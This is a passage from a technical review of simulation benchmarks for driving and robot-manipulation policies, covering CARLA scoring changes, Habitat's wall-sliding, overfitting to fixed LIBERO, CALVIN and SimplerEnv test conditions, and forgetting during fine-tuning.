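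The car from the first example shows the difference. If its only infractions are collisions with vehicles, I = 0.8 means one every 2.3 km. On a 10 km route it would score:

| Stops after | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 12.8 | 12.4 |
| 4 km | 16.4 | 18.0 |
| 5 km | 16.4 | 19.8 |
| 7 km | 14.7 | 22.3 |
| 10 km | 10.7 | 24.6 |

Two later papers each adopted one correction. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) reports the normalized score on the long validation routes and the official score on shorter ones. Its planner, which reads object positions directly from the simulator, scores 28.6, compared with 61.55 for the rule-based expert. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2.1 formula and no early stopping. In its tests, adding a module that warns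 of collisions raised TF++'s score from 4.44 to 5.07. Route completion also rose, from 39% to 42%, so the gain did not come from stopping the car sooner.

On the same routes, TF++ without Town 13 training scores 1.08 under the old formula without early stopping, 3.73 under the old formula with early stopping, 2.12 under the normalized score, and 4.44 in separate runs under version 2.1. None of these differences reflects driving skill. CARLA advises against comparing scores across the two versions.

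### Sliding along walls

Habitat is a simulator in which virtual robots move through 3D scans of real buildings. In its point-goal task, the robot starts in an unfamiliar place, receives the goal's position relative to its own, and has to get there and issue a stop command. Besides success rate, researchers report success weighted by path length (SPL), which gives a successful episode less credit the longer the robot's path was. If Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ the length of the robot's path and ℓᵢ* the length of the shortest one, then

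SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ* / max(ℓᵢ, ℓᵢ*)

By default, a robot in Habitat that drives into a wall at an angle slides along it instead of stopping. Video games commonly do this to make steering smoother for players. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found that policies trained by reinforcement learning had learned to exploit sliding by pressing forward against obstacles to get around corners. Habitat also measured each such move as a straight line, even where that line passed through the obstacle, so the path counted as shorter than it was. The physical robot can't slide this way because its bump sensors make it stop on contact.

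Sliding made policies look better than they were, and policies could learn to use it, whereas the physics error that threw cans out of baskets in RoboTwin made policies look worse than they were.

To see how much this mattered, Kadian and colleagues put cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 meter lab room, scanned it, and loaded the scan into Habitat. They ran nine policies from the same starting points to the same goals in both the room and the simulator. With three obstacle layouts, five goals and three repetitions, that made 405 physical episodes, which took about 40 hours, and 405 simulated ones.

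They summarize the match with the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient. If policy i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ on the robot, it is the ordinary Pearson correlation over all policies:

SRCC = cov(s, r) / (σₛ σᵣ)

A coefficient of 1 means real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, and 0 means there is no linear relation. With the settings of a 2019 Habitat competition, the coefficient was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for success. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in the simulator, while their real success rates varied widely. A reader can learn very little about which policy is better from scores clustered near 100%, whatever the cause.

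The team then tried every combination of sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. Turning sliding off and adding no movement error gave the best match, 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL. With those settings, the simulator put 5 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order by SPL, down from 9.

These coefficients are imprecise because they come from only nine policies. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.55 to 0.75 for the first success figure and from 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. The team also chose the new settings using the same policies and room it used to report the improvement, so the improvement might be smaller in another building. The coefficient isn't the only evidence against sliding, though, since the simulator allowed a move that the robot could not make.

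The results are mixed on whether *training* with sliding harms a policy. On the physical robot, the three policies trained with sliding averaged an SPL of 0.61, and the six trained without it averaged 0.55, though the two groups also differed in how much movement error they trained with. But in simulated homes and offices full of furniture, turning sliding off cut the first group's average from 0.61 to 0.34 and the second group's only from 0.63 to 0.46. The physical robot's test room, which had a few cardboard boxes, may have been too easy to expose a reliance on sliding.

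### The same setting five years later

After this work, most researchers turned sliding off, but Habitat still left it on by default. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) checked the released code of six navigation methods and found that five turned sliding off, while FGPrompt kept the default.

FGPrompt does image-goal navigation, in which the robot sees a photo and must find the spot from which someone took it. Its published success rate was 92%, close to the 94% of a much larger model called DEBiT. DEBiT's vision module had first trained on judging the relative position of two camera views, whereas FGPrompt had learned everything from navigation rewards. The comparison suggested that this extra training was unnecessary. Monaci and colleagues retrained both designs under equal conditions:

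| Design | Success with sliding (%) | Success without sliding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGPrompt | 83.6 | 31.7 |
| DEBiT | 90.5 | 81.7 |

DEBiT leads in both columns, so the ranking doesn't change. But its lead grows from 7 points to 50, and the argument that a small network can do without the extra training no longer holds.

FGPrompt's design appears to have learned more than how to slide. When Monaci and colleagues took the version trained with sliding and ran it without, it succeeded 54.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the version trained without sliding from the start. Further training without sliding raised its success rate to 65.7%. Its vision module was also better at working out where the photo had been taken. A small network given the module's output placed the goal within 2 meters and 20 degrees in 41.6% of cases, compared with 31.9% for the other version.

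Their explanation is that a policy that starts from scratch and can't slide keeps getting stuck, so it rarely comes near the goal during training and gets little practice at recognizing it. DEBiT could already compare images, so it didn't need sliding during training. When it was trained with sliding and tested without it, it scored only 59.5%. Sliding can therefore help train a policy from scratch, even though it makes a poor test condition.

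### What the repairs could reward next

Both repairs leave the policies and the test routes or rooms unchanged and stop rewarding one particular behavior, parking in one case and pushing along walls in the other. Someone had to know about each behavior before making the repair. Neither repair covers other bad behaviors, and both scoring formulas and simulators still have flaws that can reward them.

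Under version 2.1 of the CARLA formula, driving on is the better choice for a car whose infractions keep coming at a steady rate, but a car that has been lucky so far can still score better by parking. Suppose a car has completed 80% of its route without an infraction and a difficult junction lies ahead. If it parks, it scores 80. If it drives on, hits one vehicle and finishes, it scores 100/1.7, or 59. Parking has the higher expected score whenever a collision is more likely than not.

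A car that has already had many collisions has the opposite incentive. Under the old formula, hitting a vehicle raised the score only if it increased the distance covered by more than two thirds, however many collisions had come before. Under the new one, the first collision must increase the distance by more than 70%, but the ninth by only about 11%. In the tests of Koran and colleagues, TF++ averaged about eight collisions per route. A policy trained on this score could learn to force its way through traffic once it has hit enough cars. This risk is inferred from the formula, not from the behavior of any entry.

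Turning sliding off in Habitat could encourage a robot to stop before it reaches the goal. When trained without sliding, FGPrompt's design failed mostly by issuing the stop command too far from the goal. Monaci and colleagues attribute this to too little practice, but their training reward may also contribute. It deducts 0.01 for every step, so a robot that is likely to stay stuck loses less by stopping where it is.

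Tuning a simulator to the correlation coefficient also makes the coefficient a target. A lab can raise it without improving the simulator by adding a policy that fails both in simulation and in the real world, because one point far from the rest can dominate a Pearson correlation. Like mean maximum rank violation, the coefficient ignores an error that shifts every policy's score by the same amount.

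## Fixed test conditions and policies that learn only those conditions

A success rate can overstate competence if the test covers too few situations, even when the checker, scoring formula and simulator are sound. Suppose that in every test episode the cup stands within a few centimeters of where it stood in training, and the robot always gets the same instruction at that table. A policy can then succeed by recognizing the table and repeating one motion. It doesn't need to find the cup or read the instruction, so a perfect score is no evidence that it can do either.

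*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the LIBERO benchmark's test tasks repeat its training tasks, with the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and success conditions. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small for a person to notice. This mattered less for LIBERO's original purpose, studying knowledge transfer, but labs now report LIBERO scores as evidence of general ability.

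### A policy with no language input

Jiang and colleagues looked for a shortcut, a way to reach a high score without the ability the test is supposed to measure. They trained a deliberately small policy of about 90 million parameters, which they call a probe. It combines a pretrained image encoder, DINOv2, with a small network that outputs motions, and has no pretraining on robot data and no language encoder. Instead of an instruction, it receives the task's number and uses it to look up a set of values learned in training. Those values start out random, so none of the instruction's meaning reaches the policy.

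| Benchmark | Probe (%) | Best reported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, Spatial suite | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| LIBERO, Object suite | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LIBERO, Goal suite | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| LIBERO, Long suite | 92.4 | 98.8 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomized scenes | 59.4 | 96.1 |
| RoboCasa | 18.8 | 79.2 |

On three of the four LIBERO suites, the probe comes within a point of the best results reported for policies not fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. It also beats OpenVLA, a widely cited VLA with 7 billion parameters, on all four suites, with a 39-point lead on the Long suite.

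The team trained one probe per suite and reported the best of several checkpoints (saved stages of training), which somewhat inflates the scores. On LIBERO, the final checkpoints average 95.1%, compared with 97.6% for the best ones. Even 95.1% is high for a policy that can't follow any instruction outside its list.

The probe's LIBERO score overstates how well it would perform in any use that involves new instructions. This doesn't show whether VLAs with similar scores have the same problem, since a policy that understands language would do well on LIBERO too. Jiang and colleagues claim only that the score doesn't distinguish policies that understand language from those that don't.

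The probe's low scores on RoboTwin and RoboCasa show that this shortcut isn't enough to get a top score there, but they don't show that those benchmarks measure language understanding, because a small policy can fail for many other reasons. On SimplerEnv, where the instructions don't come from a small fixed list, the team gave the probe a text encoder and it still scored 0%. A good average can also include points from tasks that are easy to pass. The probe succeeded 100% of the time on RoboTwin's bottle-shaking task, whose original checker doesn't require any shaking.

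### Moving the blocks

CALVIN's most common test trains a policy in three table scenes and tests it in a fourth, on chains of five instructions. The score is the average number of instructions completed. In training, the colored blocks can start anywhere within a certain range, but the released test always puts them in the same places. Jiang and colleagues redrew the blocks' positions from the training range and left everything else unchanged:

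| Policy | Fixed positions | Redrawn positions | Loss | Loss as a share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 0.50 | 21% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 23% |
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 1.03 | 25% |

X-VLA completed all five instructions in 70.9% of chains with the fixed positions and 45.9% with the redrawn ones. Each policy ran 1,000 chains in each condition, so sampling error is far too small to explain the drops in success.

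If blocks in use can start anywhere in the range, all three scores are inflated. The gap between scores with fixed and redrawn positions also widens from RoboFlamingo to X-VLA. But success with redrawn positions rises too, so the policies are not getting worse. X-VLA loses the most when positions are redrawn, yet it still scores highest and nearly matches GR-1's score on the easier test with fixed positions.

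Jiang and colleagues interpret the losses as overfitting to a narrow part of the training range. The fixed positions could instead be easier than average for any policy. The three policies lose similar shares of their scores, which fits this explanation. None of them trained in the fourth scene, so any overfitting to its block positions would have had to come from how labs chose their designs and checkpoints. The scores are inflated under either explanation.

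Testing only on new samples from the benchmarks' official generators would not have revealed the problem. When the team drew new chains from CALVIN's generator, which keeps the blocks where they were, the three averages moved by at most 0.11. On LIBERO, the team drew new starting states from the official generator and ran 10,000 episodes for each of three policies, and success rates changed by less than one percentage point. The policies had therefore not memorized particular test episodes, and a lab that tests only on new samples from the same narrow generator will get nearly the same high score.

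The team also altered a SimplerEnv task in which the robot has to stack a green block on a yellow one. They reversed the colors in the instruction, started the blocks on top of support blocks instead of on the table, or redrew the positions of the blocks and the arm. Each figure is a success rate over 288 episodes:

| Policy | Original (%) | Blocks on supports (%) | New positions (%) | Colors reversed (%) |
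|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 59.7 | 31.3 | 55.6 | 53.1 |
| Dexbotic | 44.8 | 27.4 | 38.9 | 47.6 |
| InternVLA-M1 | 25.3 | 20.8 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| CogACT | 20.8 | 22.2 | 10.8 | 9.7 |

The supports hurt the two best policies most. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because the test has one fixed camera, which makes it hard to judge how high or how far away a block is. A policy can avoid the problem by assuming that every block sits on the table, which is always true in the official test. We therefore can't tell from the original score whether a policy perceives depth or relies on this assumption.

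The gap is again widest for the policy that ends up highest. The team describes all three changes as in-distribution, but the training data provides little support for this. Of the 53,192 training demonstrations, 41 have the official color order and 30 have the reverse. All of them come from a physical robot, whereas the test is simulated.

### Training next to the test

Policies for SimplerEnv's stacking task are usually trained on recordings of a physical robot, so they have to cope with the change from real images to simulated ones. But SimplerEnv doesn't restrict the training data, so a lab can avoid this change by recording demonstrations in the simulator, under conditions close to the test's. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a policy can cope with the change.

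Jiang and colleagues deliberately trained policies on close variations of a benchmark's fixed test conditions. The SimplerEnv robot test they used has four tasks, each with 24 fixed starting states. For every starting state, they used a scripted expert to record five demonstrations, with the objects shifted by a few millimeters and turned by up to 15 degrees. They trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy for each task on that task's 120 demonstrations. In total, the four policies succeeded in 91 of 96 test episodes, or 94.8%. X-VLA, a model with 0.9 billion parameters and broad pretraining on real and simulated data, has a reported score of 92 of 96, or 95.8%.

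The 90-million-parameter probe, a larger model of the same basic design, scored 0% after training on the physical robot's recordings. The small policies' success must therefore come mostly from where their data were collected. Their 94.8% is a biased estimate because the team chose fixes to the demonstration generator to show that a high score was possible. The score is also not evidence that X-VLA got its own score this way.

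This experiment shows that a policy can score 95% on SimplerEnv either by transferring successfully from real to simulated images or without any transfer at all. It doesn't measure inflation, because the team reports no tests of the small policies away from the 24 starting states. Jiang and colleagues propose that the benchmark restrict its training data or require each lab to report how close its data are to the test.

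### Two altered versions of LIBERO

In October 2025, two groups released versions of LIBERO with altered test conditions. One of them, LIBERO-PRO, varies five things: the look and size of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. Changing the task means, for example, asking for a different object in a familiar scene.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested OpenVLA and two other VLAs, π0 and its successor π0.5. They report that all three scored above 90% on standard LIBERO but nearly always failed when positions or tasks changed. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenVLA and π0 scored 0% on every suite under both kinds of change. π0.5 scored between 8% and 38% with the objects' positions swapped, but at most 1% with a new task. The policies tended to reach for the place where the object had been in training. Even with the object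 removed, the arm went through the grasping motion in the empty spot.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, generated 10,030 altered tasks with seven kinds of change: object layout, camera, the robot's starting pose, wording, lighting, background and image noise. Their first tests covered ten policies, including these three:

| Policy | Standard LIBERO (%) | Camera (%) | Robot's starting pose (%) | Wording (%) | Layout (%) |
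|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 31.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 |

All three LIBERO scores greatly overstate how often the policies would succeed on a robot that will meet such conditions. When the robot's starting pose changes, the success rate drops by 72 points for OpenVLA and 88 for π0, yet π0 still succeeds slightly more often. In every column of this table, the policy with the higher LIBERO score also does better after the change.

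The camera changes include doubling the distance to the scene and moving the camera around it by 15 to 75 degrees. These seem large, although Fei and colleagues describe some of their changes as modest. Hardware also explains part of the differences. OpenVLA-OFT has a second camera on the robot's wrist, and a version without it succeeded in only 16.8% of episodes after the camera changes. In another test, with the main camera blacked out, three policies with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of episodes.

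The team also tested changes in pairs, with 2,000 trials of OpenVLA-OFT per condition. Let s₀₀ be the success rate without any change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. If the two changes did their damage independently, then

s₁₁ = s₁₀ · s₀₁ / s₀₀

For example, if the first three rates were 100%, 60% and 80%, the formula would predict 48% for both changes together. The measured rates were consistently lower than the formula predicted. A home differs from a lab in many ways at once, so tests of single changes probably understate the inflation.

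### Do the policies read their instructions?

Both groups found evidence that the policies largely ignore language. Zhou, Xu and colleagues replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with a string of random letters, and the robot moved in nearly the same way. When they replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success rate hardly changed on the Object suite, though it fell sharply on the Long suite. They also asked for tomato sauce in a scene where the policies had learned to pick up alphabet soup, and success dropped to nearly zero because the policies tended to keep picking up the soup.

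Fei and colleagues' conclusion that the policies tend to ignore instructions completely is stronger than their own results support. A policy that ignored language would lose nothing when the wording changed, but OpenVLA-OFT lost 16 points and OpenVLA lost 50. In SimplerEnv's stacking task, such a policy would build the wrong stack after the colors were reversed, yet X-VLA and Dexbotic still succeeded about half the time.

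A better explanation is that policies trained on LIBERO learn to choose a motion mostly from the scene, because the scene there usually identifies the task. The probe's scores fit this explanation. The probe receives only the task's number, which is nearly all a policy needs from the instruction.

The near-zero results on LIBERO-PRO's altered tasks also need checking, because Chen and colleagues found a bug there that took some of the instructions from outdated filenames. The bug is unlikely to fully explain the results, since the tomato sauce test supports the same conclusion and comes from a different benchmark. The bug should affect the results for swapped positions less, because the instruction stays the same in those tests.

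### Overfitting or weak generalization

Jiang and colleagues object that the inputs in LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus lie outside LIBERO's training distribution. A policy that has seen only one camera position may fail with another because it generalizes weakly, rather than because it has fitted a narrow test. Resampling the block positions in CALVIN avoids this ambiguity, since the policies had seen blocks throughout the range of positions.

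The objection is right about what the drops in success rate can prove, and it matters when a lab decides what to fix. More varied demonstrations are an obvious remedy if a policy was trained with only one camera position, but more data of the same kind may not help if the policy fails on conditions its training data already cover.

The LIBERO score overstates how well the robot will work in a kitchen where the camera hangs somewhere else, whether the policy overfitted or generalizes weakly. Weak generalization also can't explain the blank-instruction result, because the policy succeeded even though a blank instruction is outside the training distribution.

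None of these tests shows degradation, since both groups tested only finished policies.

### Scores on the altered versions in 2026

When Fei and colleagues released LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT had the highest total, 69.6%, among policies that hadn't trained on the benchmark's altered scenes. Some policies from late 2026 still score close to that. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 69.2% overall, with 80.4% at the easiest of five difficulty levels and 53.3% at the hardest. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), in which a language model directs an existing VLA, reports 72.2%, and *NF-VLA* (2026) reports 72.6%.

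Others score much higher. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for a policy called ABot-M0, again without extra training. *ΔWAM* (2026) reaches 87.8%, although only 60.9% after camera changes, and *Flex-π* (2026) reaches 88.6%. The variation contrasts with standard LIBERO, where nearly all of these policies look alike:

| Policy | Standard LIBERO (%) | LIBERO-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JAM (Wan) | 98.2 | 64.5 |
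| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.6 |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8 | 80.0 |
| JAM (Ovis-U1) | 96.8 | 79.9 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 85.7 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 87.8 |
| Flex-π | 98.4 | 88.6 |

Small differences in the right-hand column mean little. *Flex-π* describes a bug in the released LIBERO-Plus code that adds camera-view and starting-state labels to the instructions in the six categories where the wording should stay the same. Its own figure comes from corrected instructions, but evaluations that used the uncorrected code may have given policies lower scores because the instructions were garbled.

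The two JAM policies come from *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 1,506 of the 10,030 altered tasks. JAM (Wan) scores 1.4 points higher than the other on standard LIBERO but more than 15 points lower on LIBERO-Plus, so anyone choosing by the standard benchmark would pick the less robust policy.

Within each design, however, standard LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus scores rise together. Yu and colleagues trained seven versions of each design, with different ways of learning from future camera images. In the design behind JAM (Wan), standard LIBERO rose from 95.3% in the plainest version to 98.2% in the best, and LIBERO-Plus rose from 45.6% to 64.5%. In the other design, standard LIBERO rose from 90.2% to 96.8% and LIBERO-Plus from 61.4% to 79.9%, so the gap between the scores narrowed in both. A higher LIBERO score can therefore be good evidence of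 greater robustness when a lab compares versions of one policy, but poor evidence when it compares different designs.

A policy with a higher overall score sometimes scores lower in a single category. JAM (Ovis-U1) beats an earlier policy with the same architecture by 14.7 points overall but scores 49.2% on new starting poses of the robot, compared with 54.8% for the earlier policy. Chance could easily explain this apparent degradation, because the categories average about 215 episodes each.

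### When the altered test becomes the target

Labs can also fit policies to a suite that exposes overfitting. Fei and colleagues showed this when they used the pipeline behind LIBERO-Plus to generate more than 20,000 training demonstrations. Further training on them raised the total success rate of a version of OpenVLA-OFT from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% after camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new robot starting poses. No category got worse, so the policy did improve on the altered tasks. But the total is weak evidence of how it would handle a kind of change the pipeline doesn't produce, for the same reason as with the policies trained next to SimplerEnv's test.

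The LIBERO-Plus leaderboard lists policies trained on such data separately, so this form of fitting is visible. But it doesn't show when a lab has used the suite to choose between designs. Yu and colleagues picked the versions for their main comparison from a table of results on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus. Their versions differ by far more than the sampling error of about one point, so JAM's lead can't be due to lucky picks. Still, once a suite has been used to choose a model, it is no longer a held-out test for that model. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) introduces another suite, which changes the hardware setup, such as the camera's position and the height of the table.

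So LIBERO-Plus is already a target to some extent, but progress on it has been uneven. When the robot starts in new poses, *ΔWAM* reports a success rate of 96.2%, while the best result that Fei and colleagues listed for the suite in 2025 was 46.2%. But after camera changes it reports 60.9%, which is lower than the 65.1% that a version of π0 had already reached in their list. LIBERO-PRO has proved harder. A policy that Xu and colleagues designed specifically to follow new instructions averaged 27% across the swapped positions and new tasks, compared with 11% for π0.5.

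The highest scores on those two changes come from a different kind of policy. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, trained a general vision-language model with 27 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. It looks at the camera images, reasons in text and outputs the next position of the robot's hand. Their comparison with π0.5 uses earlier published results for π0.5, and both policies learned from LIBERO's standard tasks:

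| Test | π0.5 (%) | Reasoning model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 96.9 | 74.4 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 85.7 | 62.2 |
| LIBERO-PRO, swapped positions | 20.8 | 57.5 |
| LIBERO-PRO, new task | 0.75 | 57.4 |

Most changes in LIBERO-Plus affect what the robot sees, and the trained motion often still works. The two policies' scores drop by about the same amount there, and π0.5 stays ahead. When the robot has to move differently, π0.5 does worse than the other policy. So a policy can score 86% on a suite built to test robustness and still fail almost every time someone asks for something new in a familiar scene.

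Which policy is better overall depends on how often the omitted cases occur. If those cases are rearranged objects, π0.5 scores 22.5 points higher than the other policy on the tested cases and 36.7 points lower on the omitted ones. The two policies therefore perform equally well overall when omitted cases make up 22.5 / (22.5 + 36.7), or 38%, of the total. A robot that encounters rearranged objects more often than that would do better with the policy that scores 74% on LIBERO, provided the user can accept about four seconds of reasoning time before each move, even on very fast hardware.

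## Fine-tuning that improves one task and damages others

Several studies of fine-tuning measure the same tasks before and after training, so they can detect degradation, unlike the tests of finished policies in the last section. Some find that a policy loses most of its earlier abilities, and others find that it loses almost none. The training method explains most of the difference.

### What the training loss omits

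Suppose a policy can already open drawers and wipe tables, and a lab fine-tunes it on 50 demonstrations of putting a cup on a shelf. Imitation learning adjusts the policy's weights θ, the numbers that determine its behavior, to minimize a loss:

L(θ; D) = −(1/|D|) Σ log π_θ(a | s, c)

The sum runs over every recorded moment in the demonstrations D. At each moment, s is what the robot observed, c is the instruction, a is the action the person took, and π_θ(a | s, c) is the probability the policy assigns to that action. The loss falls as the policy assigns more probability to the person's actions.

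Every moment in D comes from the cup task, so the loss stays the same whether or not the policy can still open a drawer. But both tasks use the same weights, so a change that makes the right cup motion more likely also changes what the policy does in front of a drawer, and nothing in the training corrects the damage. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the damage is severe.

The loss also has no term for other cups, other shelves or a camera in a different place. How the policy handles those depends on what it generalizes from the 50 demonstrations and its earlier training.

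### Three tests of one fine-tuned policy

*Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (Yadav, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested each fine-tuned policy on the new task as demonstrated, on the new task with changes such as different objects, backgrounds or camera angles, and on other tasks the original policy could be expected to do.

In simulation, they started from a version of the VLA π0 trained on 117 LIBERO tasks. They fine-tuned it separately on three new tasks, such as turning on a stove and putting a pot on it, with about 45 demonstrations of each, and tested it at intervals during training. As training continued, success on the new task rose while success on a sample of 20 earlier tasks fell. After too much training, success on the new task began to fall too, probably because the policy could no longer recover from small mistakes that never occur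 in the demonstrations. At every stage, the policy did much worse when objects had moved or the background had changed.

Changing the learning rate did not solve the problem. A higher rate, which makes each training step change the weights more, reduced all three scores to nearly zero. A lower rate preserved more of the policy's earlier abilities, but they still declined gradually, and the policy did worse on variations of the new task.

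Only the falling scores on earlier tasks clearly show degradation, because the policy could do those tasks before. Scores on variations of the new task are low, but the original policy had little success with the LIBERO variations, so fine-tuning raised those scores, though by less than it raised scores in the demonstrated setting. A lab that tests only the demonstrated setting will miss both the decline on earlier tasks and the low scores on variations.

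The physical tests used a single arm and two new tasks, wiping a whiteboard (50 demonstrations) and putting a plate in a dish rack (100). The team recorded each task in one setup with small variations, such as five starting positions for the eraser. The standard fine-tuning methods succeeded in 70 to 80% of trials in the demonstrated settings but only 30 to 50% on average in new ones.

### Old data and averaged weights

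An obvious remedy is to train on old and new data together, so that the loss includes some of the earlier tasks. The joint training data was 80% new-task data and 20% original data in the physical tests, and half of each in simulation. Joint training nearly always preserved performance on other tasks better than training on the new task alone, but it did not always help with variations of the new task. It also requires the old data, which companies often keep private.

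Yadav and colleagues propose another remedy, RETAIN, which averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − a) · θ_pre + a · θ_ft

Here θ_pre and θ_ft are the original and fine-tuned weights, and a is a number between 0 and 1. Writing the formula as θ = θ_pre + a(θ_ft − θ_pre) shows that RETAIN keeps a fraction, a, of the change from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.2 to 0.6 and a is 0.5, the final weight is 0.4. The averaging needs no further training, and a lab can use it after joint training as well.

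In the physical tests, RETAIN scored more than 60% on the plate task in new settings and close to 80% on the whiteboard task. It matched the original policy on other tasks, tested in 44 trials of 17 instructions such as closing a drawer or putting a marker in a cup. Joint training combined with averaging did best almost everywhere.

The physical scores include partial credit, so they are not success rates in the usual sense. On the whiteboard task, a trial earns 0.2 for picking up the eraser, 0.6 for placing it on the board and 1.0 only for erasing at least 90% of the text. A policy that always places the eraser on the board but never wipes would average 60%, more than the 50% earned by a policy that cleans the board in half its trials and does nothing in the rest. Yadav and colleagues observed that policies fine-tuned only on the new task tended to complete it or fail entirely, while RETAIN's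 usually got at least partway, so RETAIN's lead in completed tasks may be smaller than its lead in points. With ten trials per evaluation, a score's standard error can be as large as 16 points. The improvement appeared on both tasks, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

It is unclear why averaging works. Stopping the training early would not give the same weights, because fine-tuning follows a curved path through the space of possible weights and the average lies on a straight line between the path's two ends. Yadav and colleagues cite research on image and language models showing that error stays low along such a line. Training tends to stop near the edge of the low-error region, and averaging moves the weights toward the middle, where the policy may work better in new conditions.

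### How much to keep

The best value of *a* depends on the policy and the task. In simulation, the team settled on values from 0.7 to 0.9, and a policy too close to the original failed almost every time because it had learned too little of the new task. On the physical robot, 0.5 worked best in three of four cases and 0.75 in the other. The team chose *a* by testing on one altered scene and reported results on others, but no rule exists yet for choosing it without such tests.

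In simulation, averaging only the language-model weights worked about as well as averaging all the weights, so the image-processing and action-producing parts could keep their fine-tuned values. *MAPS* (2025) reports that an earlier method, ReVLA, averaged the image-processing weights instead.

In new settings, RETAIN's advantage over joint training alone grew with the amount of data used to train the original policy. Yadav and colleagues found this by repeating the plate experiment with three original policies. One had trained on 20,000 robot episodes from two universities, another on the full 76,000-episode dataset that included them, and the third on the full dataset plus a large private collection. In the demonstrated setting, averaging made a similar difference for all three. The larger datasets were probably also more varied, so the experiment can't separate the effect of quantity from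 that of variety. The results do suggest that averaging can't supply abilities the original policy never had.

A lab can repeat the procedure for each new skill. Yadav and colleagues taught a policy the plate task and then the whiteboard task, averaging after each. The final policy did better on both tasks than one given the same two rounds of joint training without averaging.

### Resistant to forgetting, given old data

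Two studies from 2026 conclude that large pretrained policies hardly forget. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained two VLAs, π0 and GR00T N1.5, by imitation on the ten tasks of a LIBERO suite, one after another. They measured forgetting as the average drop in a task's success rate between the end of training on that task and later stages.

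When training on each new task also included 20% of the data from every earlier task, forgetting averaged 2.7 percentage points for GR00T and −1.6 for π0, meaning that π0 improved slightly on old tasks. Three small policies without pretraining lost 13 to 25 points. With only 2% of the old data, the VLAs lost roughly 10 to 20 points and the small policies 40 to 50.

When trained without any old data, the VLAs lost between 56 and 76 points on the two suites tested. Penalizing changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks made little difference. The resistance in the title therefore depends on training with some old data, and the results match what Yadav and colleagues found for training only on the new task.

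When the team retrained π0 on a task it had apparently forgotten, it regained its earlier peak performance after 6 to 11% of the original number of training steps. A small policy without pretraining needed 33 to 187%. Much of what π0 had learned must therefore still have been in its weights. This quick recovery is useful to a lab that kept the demonstrations, since the retraining used all of them, but the robot still fails at the task until the policy is retrained.

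Old data can matter for the target tasks too. *RECALL* (2026) further trained a VLA on recordings of recoveries from failures in certain LIBERO tasks. When the new training used only those recordings, the best version of the model succeeded 0.4% of the time on the tasks they came from and 56.4% on the others. Mixing in the old data improved performance on the recorded tasks and preserved it on the others.

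### Reinforcement learning without old data

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, found almost no forgetting even without data from earlier tasks. They trained OpenVLA-OFT on five LIBERO tasks in turn, using reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. The policy attempted each task in groups of eight episodes, and training made the actions from episodes that beat the group's average more likely. The reward came from the simulator's success checker, which avoided the errors a learned reward model would add. Before and after this training, they also tested the policy on tasks from the same suite that the training had left out.

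The policy improved on the training tasks in all three suites, forgot at most 1 point on average, and improved on the held-out tasks by 3 to 6 points. To find out why, the team changed one part of the method at a time on the Spatial suite:

| Training | Success on the five training tasks (%) | Forgetting (points) | Success on held-out tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 56.9 | – | 51.5 |
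| Reinforcement learning, restricted updates | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Imitation instead | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, all weights free | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |

The drops in the last column are degradation. A lab that tested only the task it had just trained the policy on could miss them, particularly with imitation learning, where most of the degradation on each task came after training on that task had ended.

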